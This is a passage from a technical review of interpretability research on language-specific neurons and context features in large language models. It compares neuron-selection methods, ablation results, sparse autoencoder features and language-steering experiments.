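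The lack of improvement in the loss is harder to reconcile with the quantization model, which attributes falls in loss to new abilities. The German circuit changed how the language model made predictions that were already good. Quirke and colleagues suggest that circuits that only rearrange existing mechanisms may form differently from those that lower the loss directly, but they do not claim that their results disprove the theory.

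## Sets of language-specific neurons in multilingual models

Ablating one context neuron did far less damage in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest. Researchers studying larger multilingual models usually select hundreds or thousands of neurons per language and ablate them together, which can reveal redundant neurons that single ablations miss. But a set may mix neurons that the model needs for German with neurons that are merely active on German text, and recent studies disagree about how many of each these sets contain.

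### Neurons with a multiplicative gate

Most of these studies use models such as Llama and Mistral, whose feed-forward neurons differ from those in GPT-2 and Pythia. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe neurons that have two vectors of reading weights instead of one. Leaving out biases, the activation is

a = Swish(g · x) × (r · x)

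Here x is the rescaled residual stream, g holds the gate weights and r the ordinary read weights. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve much like GeLU. The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, as before. Some examples:

| g · x | r · x | Swish(g · x) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −0.27 | −0.40 |
| −6 | 1.5 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

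The gate mostly controls the size of the neuron's output. When the gate is open, the sign of r · x determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts w.

In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, the gate weights detect that a verb should come next, while the read and write weights both represent the word "review". The neuron therefore promotes "review" only where a verb is likely to come next. In many real neurons, however, the gate and read weights are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept, so the neuron checks for it twice.

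This kind of gate is part of a single neuron, which multiplies two inputs from the same stream within one layer. The gating proposed for the German neuron in Pythia 70M spans several layers, because units in layers 4 and 5 would use a threshold to combine the neuron's signal with a trigram.

A later neuron in a Llama model could combine the two signals more directly, with the language signal entering through the gate weights g and the trigram through the read weights r. If g · x were 3 on German text and zero elsewhere, a trigram that contributed 1 to r · x would add 2.86 to the neuron's activation in German and nothing in other languages. Because every feed-forward neuron in these models has a multiplicative gate, a gate that opens on German text is evidence that the neuron detects German, but not that it controls a later computation.

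### Selecting neurons by activation entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a selection method called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which later studies use as a baseline. For each neuron, it starts with the share of tokens in each language on which Swish(g · x) is above zero. Dividing each share by the sum of all the shares gives values p′ that add up to one. The score is their entropy:

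LAPE = −Σ p′ ln p′

Suppose a neuron is active on 80 percent of German tokens and 5 percent of tokens in each of three other languages:

| Language | Share of tokens | p′ | −p′ ln p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.80 | 0.842 | 0.145 |
| Other language 1 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.155 |
| Other language 2 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.155 |
| Other language 3 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.155 |
| Total | 0.95 | 1 | 0.61 |

With four languages, the highest possible score is ln 4, or 1.39, for a neuron that is equally active in all of them. If the example neuron were also active on 80 percent of tokens in one of the other languages, its score would be 0.92.

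The division discards the neuron's overall level of activity, so a neuron active on 8 percent of German tokens and 0.5 percent of the others would also score 0.61. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues required the share in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all shares, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They then kept the neurons with the lowest 1 percent of scores.

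Tang and colleagues measured the shares on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. LLaMA-2 70B has 2.29 million feed-forward neurons, of which about 23,000 were language-specific. English had 836, while each of the other languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,000. The second layer contained about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 about 100 each, and the last four layers more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues propose that the early neurons help convert each language into a shared representation and the late ones help convert it back into words.

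Setting the neurons for one language to zero raised perplexity mainly in that language. The clearest exception was Chinese and Japanese, whose sets shared about a quarter of their neurons. Zeroing either set also raised perplexity in the other language.

The effects on written answers were less selective. Tang and colleagues had LLaMA-2 70B answer questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The falls in score were:

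| Set deactivated | Fall in its own language | Largest fall in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 (French) |
| French | 1.69 | 1.22 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 1.62 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 1.02 (Spanish) |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 1.09 (French) |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 1.09 (Chinese) |

Deactivating random neurons changed no score by more than 0.26, so the model clearly depended on these sets. Yet deactivating three of the six sets lowered another language's score slightly more than the score of the set's own language. Small differences between scores from a language model are weak evidence, but deactivating the "Vietnamese" neurons lowered the Spanish score by 1.02, which is hard to attribute to related vocabulary.

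Tang and colleagues also raised the activations of a language's neurons to their average in that language. With this change, the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 percent. The neurons can therefore influence which language the model writes in, but this doesn't establish that the model needs them when it already writes in the right language.

### CRANE and the test of necessity

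*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) defines a set of neurons as specific to a language if ablating it harms the model's performance in that language disproportionately compared with other languages. Le and Li argue that a preference for one language is not enough to make a neuron language-specific.

One way to find candidate language-specific neurons is to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation does this by starting from an output score and working backwards, dividing the score among the components that produced it while keeping the total the same from layer to layer. A neuron's relevance for a text is the sum of its shares over the text's tokens.

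Le and Li then calculate the kurtosis of these relevance values R across all texts in a language:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

E is the average over texts, μ is the mean relevance and σ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values are close to the mean and a few are very far from it. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in 100 and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, compared with 1 for a neuron with a relevance of 1 on half of the texts and zero on the other half. Le and Li normalise the values within each layer and look for neurons that score high in the target language and low in the others.

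Kurtosis is a slightly odd way to find context neurons because it does not depend on the mean. Adding 5 to a neuron's relevance on every Vietnamese text would leave its kurtosis unchanged, so a neuron that contributed steadily to all Vietnamese text might not stand out. However, Le and Li use kurtosis only to choose candidates, which they then test by ablation.

They set the candidates to zero in LLaMA-2 7B and compared the results with LAPE sets and random sets of the same size. The tests were multiple-choice questions: MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese and Belebele in Vietnamese. To summarise each result, they defined a measure called LangSpec-F1, the harmonic mean of two ratios:

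- precision = fall in the target language / (that fall + the largest fall in another language)
- recall = fall in the target language / original score in that language

Ablating the Vietnamese set, for instance, lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 0.149 and English accuracy by 0.106. Precision is 0.149 / 0.255, or 0.58, and recall is 0.149 / 0.372, or 0.40, which gives a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47.

| Ablated set | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
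|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 | |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.383 | 0.00 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 | 0.47 |
| CRANE, English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.08 |
| random, Chinese comparison | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.15 |

Removing the LAPE set for Vietnamese left Vietnamese accuracy essentially unchanged, which supports Le and Li's main point that a set of neurons can respond preferentially to a language without being necessary for a task in that language. With CRANE's Vietnamese set removed, accuracy was no better than the 0.25 expected from guessing.

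CRANE did not reliably find language-specific sets, though. Its English set lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 0.091, almost as much as it lowered English accuracy (0.110), and its Chinese set lowered Chinese accuracy less than random neurons did. When GPT-4o scored written answers, the pattern reversed. The Chinese set reached a LangSpec-F1 of 0.46, and the Vietnamese set only 0.13. The English set scored 0.53, but a random set of the same size scored 0.44.

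Le and Li also applied the same neuron sets to the chat version of the model. Vietnamese accuracy fell from 0.407 to 0.287, so further training had not removed the model's dependence on the Vietnamese set. The Chinese set again had almost no specific effect.

The small effect of the LAPE sets here is puzzling, because Tang and colleagues found clear damage in the same 7B model. They measured perplexity, and a neuron might help a model predict Vietnamese words without helping it choose an answer to a Vietnamese question. That difference can't be the whole explanation, since the LAPE set for Vietnamese didn't lower the scores for written Vietnamese answers either. But those scores started at only 1.9 out of 10, so they had little room to fall.

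### Neurons that are less active in their own language

LAPE records only whether a gate activation is positive. A neuron that averages 2 on Japanese and 0.3 on other languages could be positive on nearly every token, in which case LAPE would miss its preference for Japanese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full distributions of gate activations in seven languages. The overlap between two distributions is the area they share, from zero if they are separate to one if they are identical.

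For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups, choosing the split that minimizes the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other. It then assigns the neuron to the language or languages in the smaller group. Only the neurons with the lowest overlaps are kept, usually 1 percent of the total.

They ablated each set by fixing its gate activations at their average over the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the results for neurons assigned to a single language were very different from those of zero ablation:

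| Language | Neurons | Negative mean in that language | Rise in loss, zero ablation | Rise in loss, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 70% | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 780 | 1% | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 616 | 2% | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 0% | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 2% | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 247 | 2% | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 27 | 4% | 0.006 | 0.009 |

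In three models, between 63 and 72 percent of the English-specific neurons had a negative average activation on English text, compared with at most 9 percent for any other language's neurons on text in that language. For example, if a neuron averages −0.1 on English and 0.7 on other languages, zero ablation on English text changes its activation by only 0.1, so later layers receive almost the same signal. Mean ablation raises it by 0.8, to the value later layers would normally receive on another language.

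The neuron in effect detects non-English text. LAPE would not select it as an English neuron, because its gate is mostly closed on English text. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found so few English neurons, although they attributed the low number to the dominance of English in the training data.

Mean ablation shows that the model is sensitive to these neurons, but the damage doesn't measure what the model loses without them. On English text, the intervention inserts a false signal that the text is in another language. Quirke and colleagues' ablation of the German neuron had the same ambiguity. To test whether the model needs the signal, researchers could fix the neurons at their English average while the model processes French text. If French predictions got much worse, the model would need these neurons to detect that the text isn't English.

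As a control, the researchers shifted the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by an average of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the damage did not come simply from making large changes to activations.

Negative averages also can't explain all of the difference between zero and mean ablation. For Spanish, mean ablation did 11 times as much damage as zero ablation, even though only 2 percent of the 616 neurons had a negative mean and the average activation on other languages was about −0.01. Those dozen or so neurons could be responsible if a few of them are influential, which would be easy to check by ablating them separately.

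The result for Chinese is weak in the table because the method assigned most of the Chinese neurons to a group shared with Japanese. Ablating the 232 neurons in this group raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. A search for neurons specific to one language would have missed most of the Chinese signal.

When the researchers used the negative English neurons to switch the model from English to another language, it wrote in the intended language 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 15 percent for the positive English neurons. The positive neurons worked better for switching from another language to English, with 96 percent compared with 71 percent for the negative neurons. These results fit the idea that the two groups carry different signals, one for English and one for other languages.

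These interventions all change only the gate. Since r · x still varies, a neuron with a fixed gate can write different amounts on different tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate is positive on about a quarter of tokens, but the full activation is positive on almost exactly half in every layer. LAPE therefore works poorly on the full activation, even though the full activation is what the neuron writes to the residual stream.

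### Which kinds of training data produce separable sets

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, asked when a model develops neurons that researchers can remove without harming its other abilities. They studied three models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. They compared one group of domains, consisting of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, with another consisting of four broad school and university subjects, all in English.

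A neuron's share for a domain is the average absolute value of its full activation in that domain, divided by the sum of these averages over the four domains in the group. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25 percent for each. In each model, between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons had a share above 60 percent for one language or for code. No neuron had such a share for a subject, although a classifier could identify the subject from the models' activations with more than 85 percent accuracy.

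Armstrong and colleagues then zeroed the 2 percent of neurons with the strongest preference for each domain and subtracted the effect of zeroing random neurons. For languages and code, the loss in the target domain rose by an average of 1.82 to 3.37, depending on the model, while the average change in the other domains was close to zero. The largest increase came from zeroing Mistral's Chinese neurons, which raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 and the loss on English by 0.013. An increase of 8.58 makes the typical probability of the correct token more than 5,000 times smaller.

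Subject sets were much less specific. They did at most 2.4 times as much damage to their own subject as to the others, on average, compared with 37 to more than 500 times for language and code sets.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separable sets of neurons form only where the training data is divided at the level of tokens. Chinese text and Python code use mostly different tokens, so updates that improve one may leave the parameters for the other largely unchanged. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training is less likely to form separate sets for them.

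The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by varying the training data. Their domains also came from different sources. The English text came from Wikipedia, the code from short programming problems, and the Spanish and Chinese from a translation collection, so some neurons may respond to the type of source. The patent neuron in Pythia is another reason for caution, because patents are in the same language as the rest of the English training text. The subject questions all had a similar format, so subjects might look more separable in natural documents.

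A better test would be to train two small models on the same biology and physics texts, but give one of them separate tokens for biology. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, only that model should develop a set of biology neurons that researchers can remove cleanly.

The sets overlapped by less than 0.3 percent, partly because of the selection method. A neuron's shares across languages add up to 100 percent, so one with a share above 60 percent for Chinese must have a share below 40 percent for Spanish. The ablations are stronger evidence that the sets are separate.

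A set of neurons for one domain can also contribute to another ability. Removing the code set lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons, although the problems were in English. In the Llama model, removing the Chinese set also lowered accuracy by 10 points. The researchers attribute this to mathematical content in the Chinese training data, though they could only presume what that data contained.

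Comparing writing systems is another way to test the token-level explanation. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used LAPE to select neurons for Hindi in its usual script and again for the same sentences in Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two sets were almost completely different. Across the languages not normally written in Latin letters, generally less than 30 percent of the neurons selected for either version were selected for both. The romanised sets shared almost no neurons with the English set.

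Larger models showed the same separation, even though they could translate romanised text reasonably well. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the selected neurons much less, especially for languages with distinctive scripts. A "Hindi" neuron may therefore track the Devanagari script or the tokens typical of Hindi text. Script can't be the only factor, because models also have separate neuron sets for English and Spanish, which both use Latin letters.

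### Whether the sets do language-specific work

The strongest evidence that some sets of neurons have language-specific functions comes from ablations with matched controls. Removing selected neurons can greatly worsen a model's performance in one language while barely affecting others, whereas removing random neurons has little effect. Verma and colleagues found this even with LAPE. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected from both normal and shuffled sentences multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. Mean ablation of the distribution-aware English set raised English loss by 1.49 in Llama-3.1-70B, about as much as in the 8B model.

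There is also good evidence that many selected neurons mostly correlate with a language. Le and Li removed whole LAPE sets with little effect on their tasks, and removing several of Tang and colleagues' sets harmed other languages as much as the ones the sets were selected for. The large effects of mean ablation could partly reflect false signals, and the results with romanised text suggest that a set's language label may be wrong even when the set is necessary.

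These findings are compatible if a typical set is a mixture. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives some direct evidence for this in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Neurons selected by | Number | Average rise in loss, own language | Average rise in loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| both LAPE and the distribution-aware method | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
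| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| the distribution-aware method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |

Ablating the neurons that both methods selected did about nine times as much damage to their own language, per neuron, as ablating those that only LAPE selected. A LAPE set seems to contain a small core that the model depends on and many neurons that matter much less. The results in the table come from mean ablation, which favours the distribution-aware method, but zero-ablating LAPE sets also raised the loss, by 0.41 on Vietnamese and 1.72 on Japanese.

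Whether "language-specific neurons" are necessary in larger models therefore depends on the selection method, the replacement value and the task. Running LAPE, CRANE and the distribution-aware method on the same model and tasks, with both kinds of ablation, would resolve much of the disagreement.

### Direct and indirect effects

None of these studies separates a set's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers. Le and Li acknowledge that masking neurons is a coarse intervention and suggest tracing specific paths in future work. The large rises in loss are therefore evidence that the sets are necessary, but not that they gate later computation. A set could affect the loss entirely by raising the logits of Chinese tokens directly, without any later layer using its signal.

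In Armstrong and colleagues' models, the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers. A neuron in the last layer can affect the output only directly, and one slightly earlier has few later layers to influence. Much of the damage in those models may therefore come from losing direct support for the right tokens. The thousands of neurons that Tang and colleagues found in the second layer of LLaMA-2 70B can act indirectly through many more layers.

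Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, come closest to measuring such an influence. In the first 20 layers of LLaMA-3 8B, they looked for neurons whose output moves the residual stream towards a region shared across languages, where sentences with the same meaning have similar representations. They then set the top 1,000 neurons for a language, about 0.2 percent of the model's total, to zero.

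In the middle layers, the model's representations of an English sentence and its Japanese translation are normally more similar than those of two unrelated sentences. Removing the selected neurons eliminated much of this difference, both in the residual stream and in feed-forward activations. Removing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Later neurons evidently respond to the early neurons' output, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the early neurons' effect on the final prediction passes through the later ones. Researchers could measure this with the method Quirke and colleagues used to isolate the German neuron's indirect effect.

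## Context features spread over many neurons

Researchers who select language-specific neurons decide which neurons belong in a set. A context feature is a direction across many neurons, so each neuron contributes with its own weight, which may be small or negative. If a model represents a context this way, ablating the neurons most selective for that context could leave most of the signal in place.

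A direction can gate a later computation as a single neuron can, because a later neuron's input is the same whether one earlier neuron or many supplied the signal. In the made-up ReLU unit for German trigrams, the start of the trigram added 2.0, the German neuron added 1.5 and the bias was −3.0. Suppose 30 neurons each add 0.05 instead of the German neuron adding 1.5. The unit still outputs 0.5 on the trigram in German text and zero without the German signal. But ablating any one of the 30 lowers the output only to 0.45, so a researcher who tested them one at a time could easily overlook the gate.

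### Learning directions from activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from a model's activations, without labelled examples. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained several on a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. Each one approximates the list of neuron activations on a token, x, as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

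Each d is the direction of one feature, a list of 512 numbers scaled to length one. Each f is the activation of that feature on the token, and b is the same for every token. The autoencoder computes f from the neuron activations with a weighted sum and a ReLU, so a feature's activation is never negative. Training minimises

squared error of the approximation + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term penalises activity, and the constant λ sets how heavily, so only a few features are active on any one token, even if there are many more features than neurons. Researchers call the collection of features a dictionary. The one that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 features, learned from 8 billion sets of activations.

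A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. Its features can replace the layer's neurons, while a sparse autoencoder's features only redescribe the neurons' activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

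Both methods are approximate. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in loss that its feed-forward layer provides.

### The Arabic and base64 features

One feature responds to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens are in this script, but they make up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where its activation is above 5. Strong activations are therefore much more specific to the script than weak ones, and they have more effect on the output.

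The feature doesn't fire on all Arabic text. It often doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another feature does. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the second, and a different feature fires on the first. Over about 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlated at 0.74 with a score for Arabic script.

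No single neuron comes close to this. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic script in only one neuron's list, in a single example. The feature's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. A feature aligned with one neuron would have one coefficient near 1 or −1 and the rest near zero. The neuron whose activation correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

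The feature for base64 text is similar. The neuron that best matches this feature has a correlation of only 0.18 with it and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Elhage and colleagues found their base64 neuron in a one-layer model too, but they had designed that model's activation function to make neurons more monosemantic. The same context can evidently have its own neuron in one model and be represented by a direction across many neurons in another.

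Bricken and colleagues point out that it is natural for languages to share neurons when they rarely appear together, as with Arabic and Korean. The model also has only 512 neurons, so dedicating one to a script that makes up 0.13 percent of the text would leave fewer for more common features. This may explain why these results seem to conflict with Gurnee and colleagues' argument that contexts are good candidates for dedicated neurons.

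The researchers chose these features because their character sets make them easy to check. In a broader comparison, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis.

The size of the dictionary affects how a context is divided into features. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 features, but three in a dictionary of 4,096: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Ablating one of the three would leave the other two in place, so testing features one at a time can underestimate a context's importance, just as testing neurons one at a time can.

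### Why these features cannot gate a later layer

When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature's activation to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also held the feature at its highest observed value while prompting the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, and the model's continuation matched the feature's Arabic label.

This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but it can't be evidence of gating, because the model has no later layer for the feature to gate. Apart from the final rescaling, the feature affects the logits only directly, so the interaction term that measures gating is zero by construction.

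The model combines contexts with tokens inside its one feed-forward layer. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than 100 features respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. Each of these features represents the combination of token and context after the model has computed it. Finding a context feature that controls how a later layer responds to something else requires a deeper model.

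### Meaning and language in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and used it to draw attribution graphs, which show which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to other features and to the output. They pruned the weaker parts of each graph and manually grouped features with related meanings.

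They gave the model three prompts that asked for the opposite of "small", one each in English, French and Chinese. The graphs had much the same structure in all three:

| Part of the computation | Location | Shared across languages? |
|---|---|---|
| The size meaning of "small" | early features on that word | yes |
| "Opposite" | middle layers, last token | yes |
| "Say large" | after "opposite" | mostly |
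| Language of the text | first few layers, last token | no |
| The word for "large" in one language | near the output | no |

The language features respond to cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text or the beginning of a Chinese document. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three pruned graphs. So the model represented the problem in much the same way in each language, but the features that most influenced its answer varied more.

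To find out how general this sharing between languages is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. The overlap was small in the first and last layers and larger in the middle. It was also larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems.

The attribution graphs describe the transcoder, so the researchers tested them by changing features in the real model:

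| Features replaced | Replacement | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "opposite" | "synonym", from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "small" | "hot", from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| language of the prompt | another language | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The early language features thus determine the language of the answer without changing its meaning. However, the interventions may not reproduce what normally happens inside the model. For the synonym swap, Lindsey and colleagues raised the new features to six times their activation on a real synonym prompt, and the answer changed only once the features reached about four times that activation.

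### Whether the language features act as a gate

The language swap looks like gating because the same meaning leads to a different word in each language. But plain addition could produce this result too. Suppose that the features for "large" add 3 to the logit of that word in every language, while the French features add 3 to every French word:

| Candidate | From the meaning | From the French features | Total |
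|---|---|---|---|
| large | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| grand (French for "large") | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| petit (French for "small") | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 大 (Chinese for "large") | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The model would answer "grand", and replacing the French features with Chinese ones would change the answer to 大. This swap would succeed even though neither signal affects how the other works, so its success is not evidence of a gate. With a gate, the French features would raise "grand" more when the meaning "large" is present than when it is absent. Lindsey and colleagues did not report that comparison.

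In the English graph, features for an English quotation mark raise "large" indirectly, by suppressing other features that would lower it and raise its equivalents in other languages. If the suppressed features fall to zero, they stop responding to small changes in their other inputs, and the English signal would then act as a gate. But an attribution graph for a single prompt shows only the contributions on that prompt, which could look the same with or without a gate.

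English also seems to be the default in this model. The shared "say large" features have stronger direct effects on "large" and "big" than on the corresponding words in other languages. Those words depend more on features specific to their own language.

Attribution graphs could miss gates that work through attention, because they treat the model's attention pattern as fixed and leave out anything a feature does by changing where a head attends. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "opposite" features seem to influence "large" in this way. If a language feature also redirected attention in a later layer, the graph would not show that effect.

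The results are case studies. The researchers say attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish come from that quarter. The intervention results are more trustworthy than the graphs alone because they are based on the original model's answers.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) also uses cross-layer transcoders, and reports a similar division between shared and language-specific features in models trained on different mixtures of languages. It finds that the models represent different languages nearly identically and decode into a specific language in the later layers. The decoding relies partly on a small set of frequently active language features in the final layers, and changing these features changes the output language. These features may act mostly by boosting one language's vocabulary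 directly, like the late Spanish and Chinese neurons in Armstrong and colleagues' models.

### What it means to switch a signal on

Whereas ablation tests whether a signal is necessary, switching it on where it is normally absent tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour. The two tests can have opposite results:

| How two signals produce an output | Remove one when both are present | Add one when both are absent |
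|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | no change | output appears |
| Both are needed | output disappears | no change |
| Their effects add | output falls | output rises |

Language signals may well fit the first row, because a text contains many clues to its language. The second row describes a strict gate.

Whether features are sufficient to produce an output depends on what else is active. The French features made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "grand" only because the prompt had already activated the features for "opposite" and "small". Swapping language features also removes the old ones, so it doesn't show whether the new ones would have been enough with the old ones still active. A signal that works only at several times its normal strength may affect the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

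### Pushing a model towards Hindi and Spanish

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used dictionary features to change which language LLaMA-3 8B writes in when a prompt leaves the choice open. Their method, Neural FOXP2, has three stages.

First, they train a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the residual stream at the last token of a prompt. The prompts express the same meanings in English, Hindi and Spanish. For each feature, the researchers measure how much more active it is in Hindi than in English, relative to its variation. They also raise the feature slightly and measure the effect on

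ΔM = probability of Hindi tokens − probability of English tokens

averaged over the first three tokens of the answer. The feature's score is the product of the two measurements, with negative values set to zero. A feature therefore has to respond to Hindi and also promote it.

In the second stage, the researchers subtract the English feature activations from the Hindi ones for each meaning and stack the differences in a matrix. They then use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the differences. Finally, they choose a run of neighbouring early-to-middle layers where these directions are strong and change little across resampled prompts.

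The third stage takes place while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. In the chosen layers, the method adds a shift along the Hindi directions. It also subtracts part of the activation pattern typical of prompts that don't specify a language, for which the model tends to choose English. It changes only the selected features, then converts them back into a residual stream vector.

The results for Hindi were:

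| Intervention | ΔM | Score for Hindi output | Leakage into Spanish | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.55 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| asking for Hindi in the prompt | −0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| random features | −0.49 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| other layers | −0.34 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| selected features without the main directions | −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| main directions across all features | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
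| full method | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

If all the probability went to Hindi and English tokens, a ΔM of −0.55 would mean about 22 percent for Hindi. A ΔM of 0.30, after the full intervention, would mean 65 percent for Hindi and still leave about a third for English. The Spanish results were almost the same, with ΔM rising from −0.52 to 0.30.

The method replaces the residual stream with the autoencoder's approximation of it, which could itself disturb the model. Random features provide a useful comparison because they went through the same process and raised ΔM by only 0.06. However, the researchers selected their features partly for raising ΔM, so some improvement on that measure was to be expected. The language score is better evidence because they did not use it to select features.

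One of the controls is weaker than Saha and colleagues claim. They set the selected features to zero during the intervention, report that the gain disappears, and conclude that the features are necessary. But the intervention changes only these features, so zeroing them removes the intervention. To test whether the model needs the features, they would have to zero them while the model reads or writes Hindi with no other intervention.

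The evidence on side effects is also thin. Leakage and loss of task performance were small, but the researchers say the method improves translation, question answering, inference and summarisation, even though the task score in their main results fell by 0.01. They also write that the method "is expected to improve" the two language measures, although they already have those results. They warn that changing a model's language could weaken its safety behaviour if that behaviour differs between languages, and that fluent Hindi could hide factual errors.

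Even if the effect sizes hold up, they show only that steering these features is enough to make Hindi more likely. ΔM adds up the probabilities of all Hindi tokens, so a uniform boost to Hindi vocabulary would raise it without any gating.

### The case for using neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers moved to learned features too quickly. They compared neurons and sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". For each task, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural examples to choose the important units and another 40 to test them.

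They judged each set of units in two ways. For faithfulness, they fixed everything outside the set at its average activation and measured how much of the preference for the right verb remained. For completeness, they fixed the set itself and measured how much of the preference the rest of the model still produced. Suppose the right verb's logit normally exceeds the wrong verb's by 4, and by 0 when every unit is fixed. If the set alone produces a lead of 3.8 and the other units alone produce 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 (ideally 1) and completeness is 0.05 (ideally 0).

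Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of the feed-forward layer, where each entry mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues used each neuron's activation before this mixing, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and needed about 100 times fewer units.

They also improved how they ranked neurons. Their method holds the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take on a given text, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. It then estimates each neuron's contribution from how much its activation changes between the singular and plural versions and how strongly the output depends on that activation. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the best results with sparse autoencoder features. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models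 supported the same conclusion.

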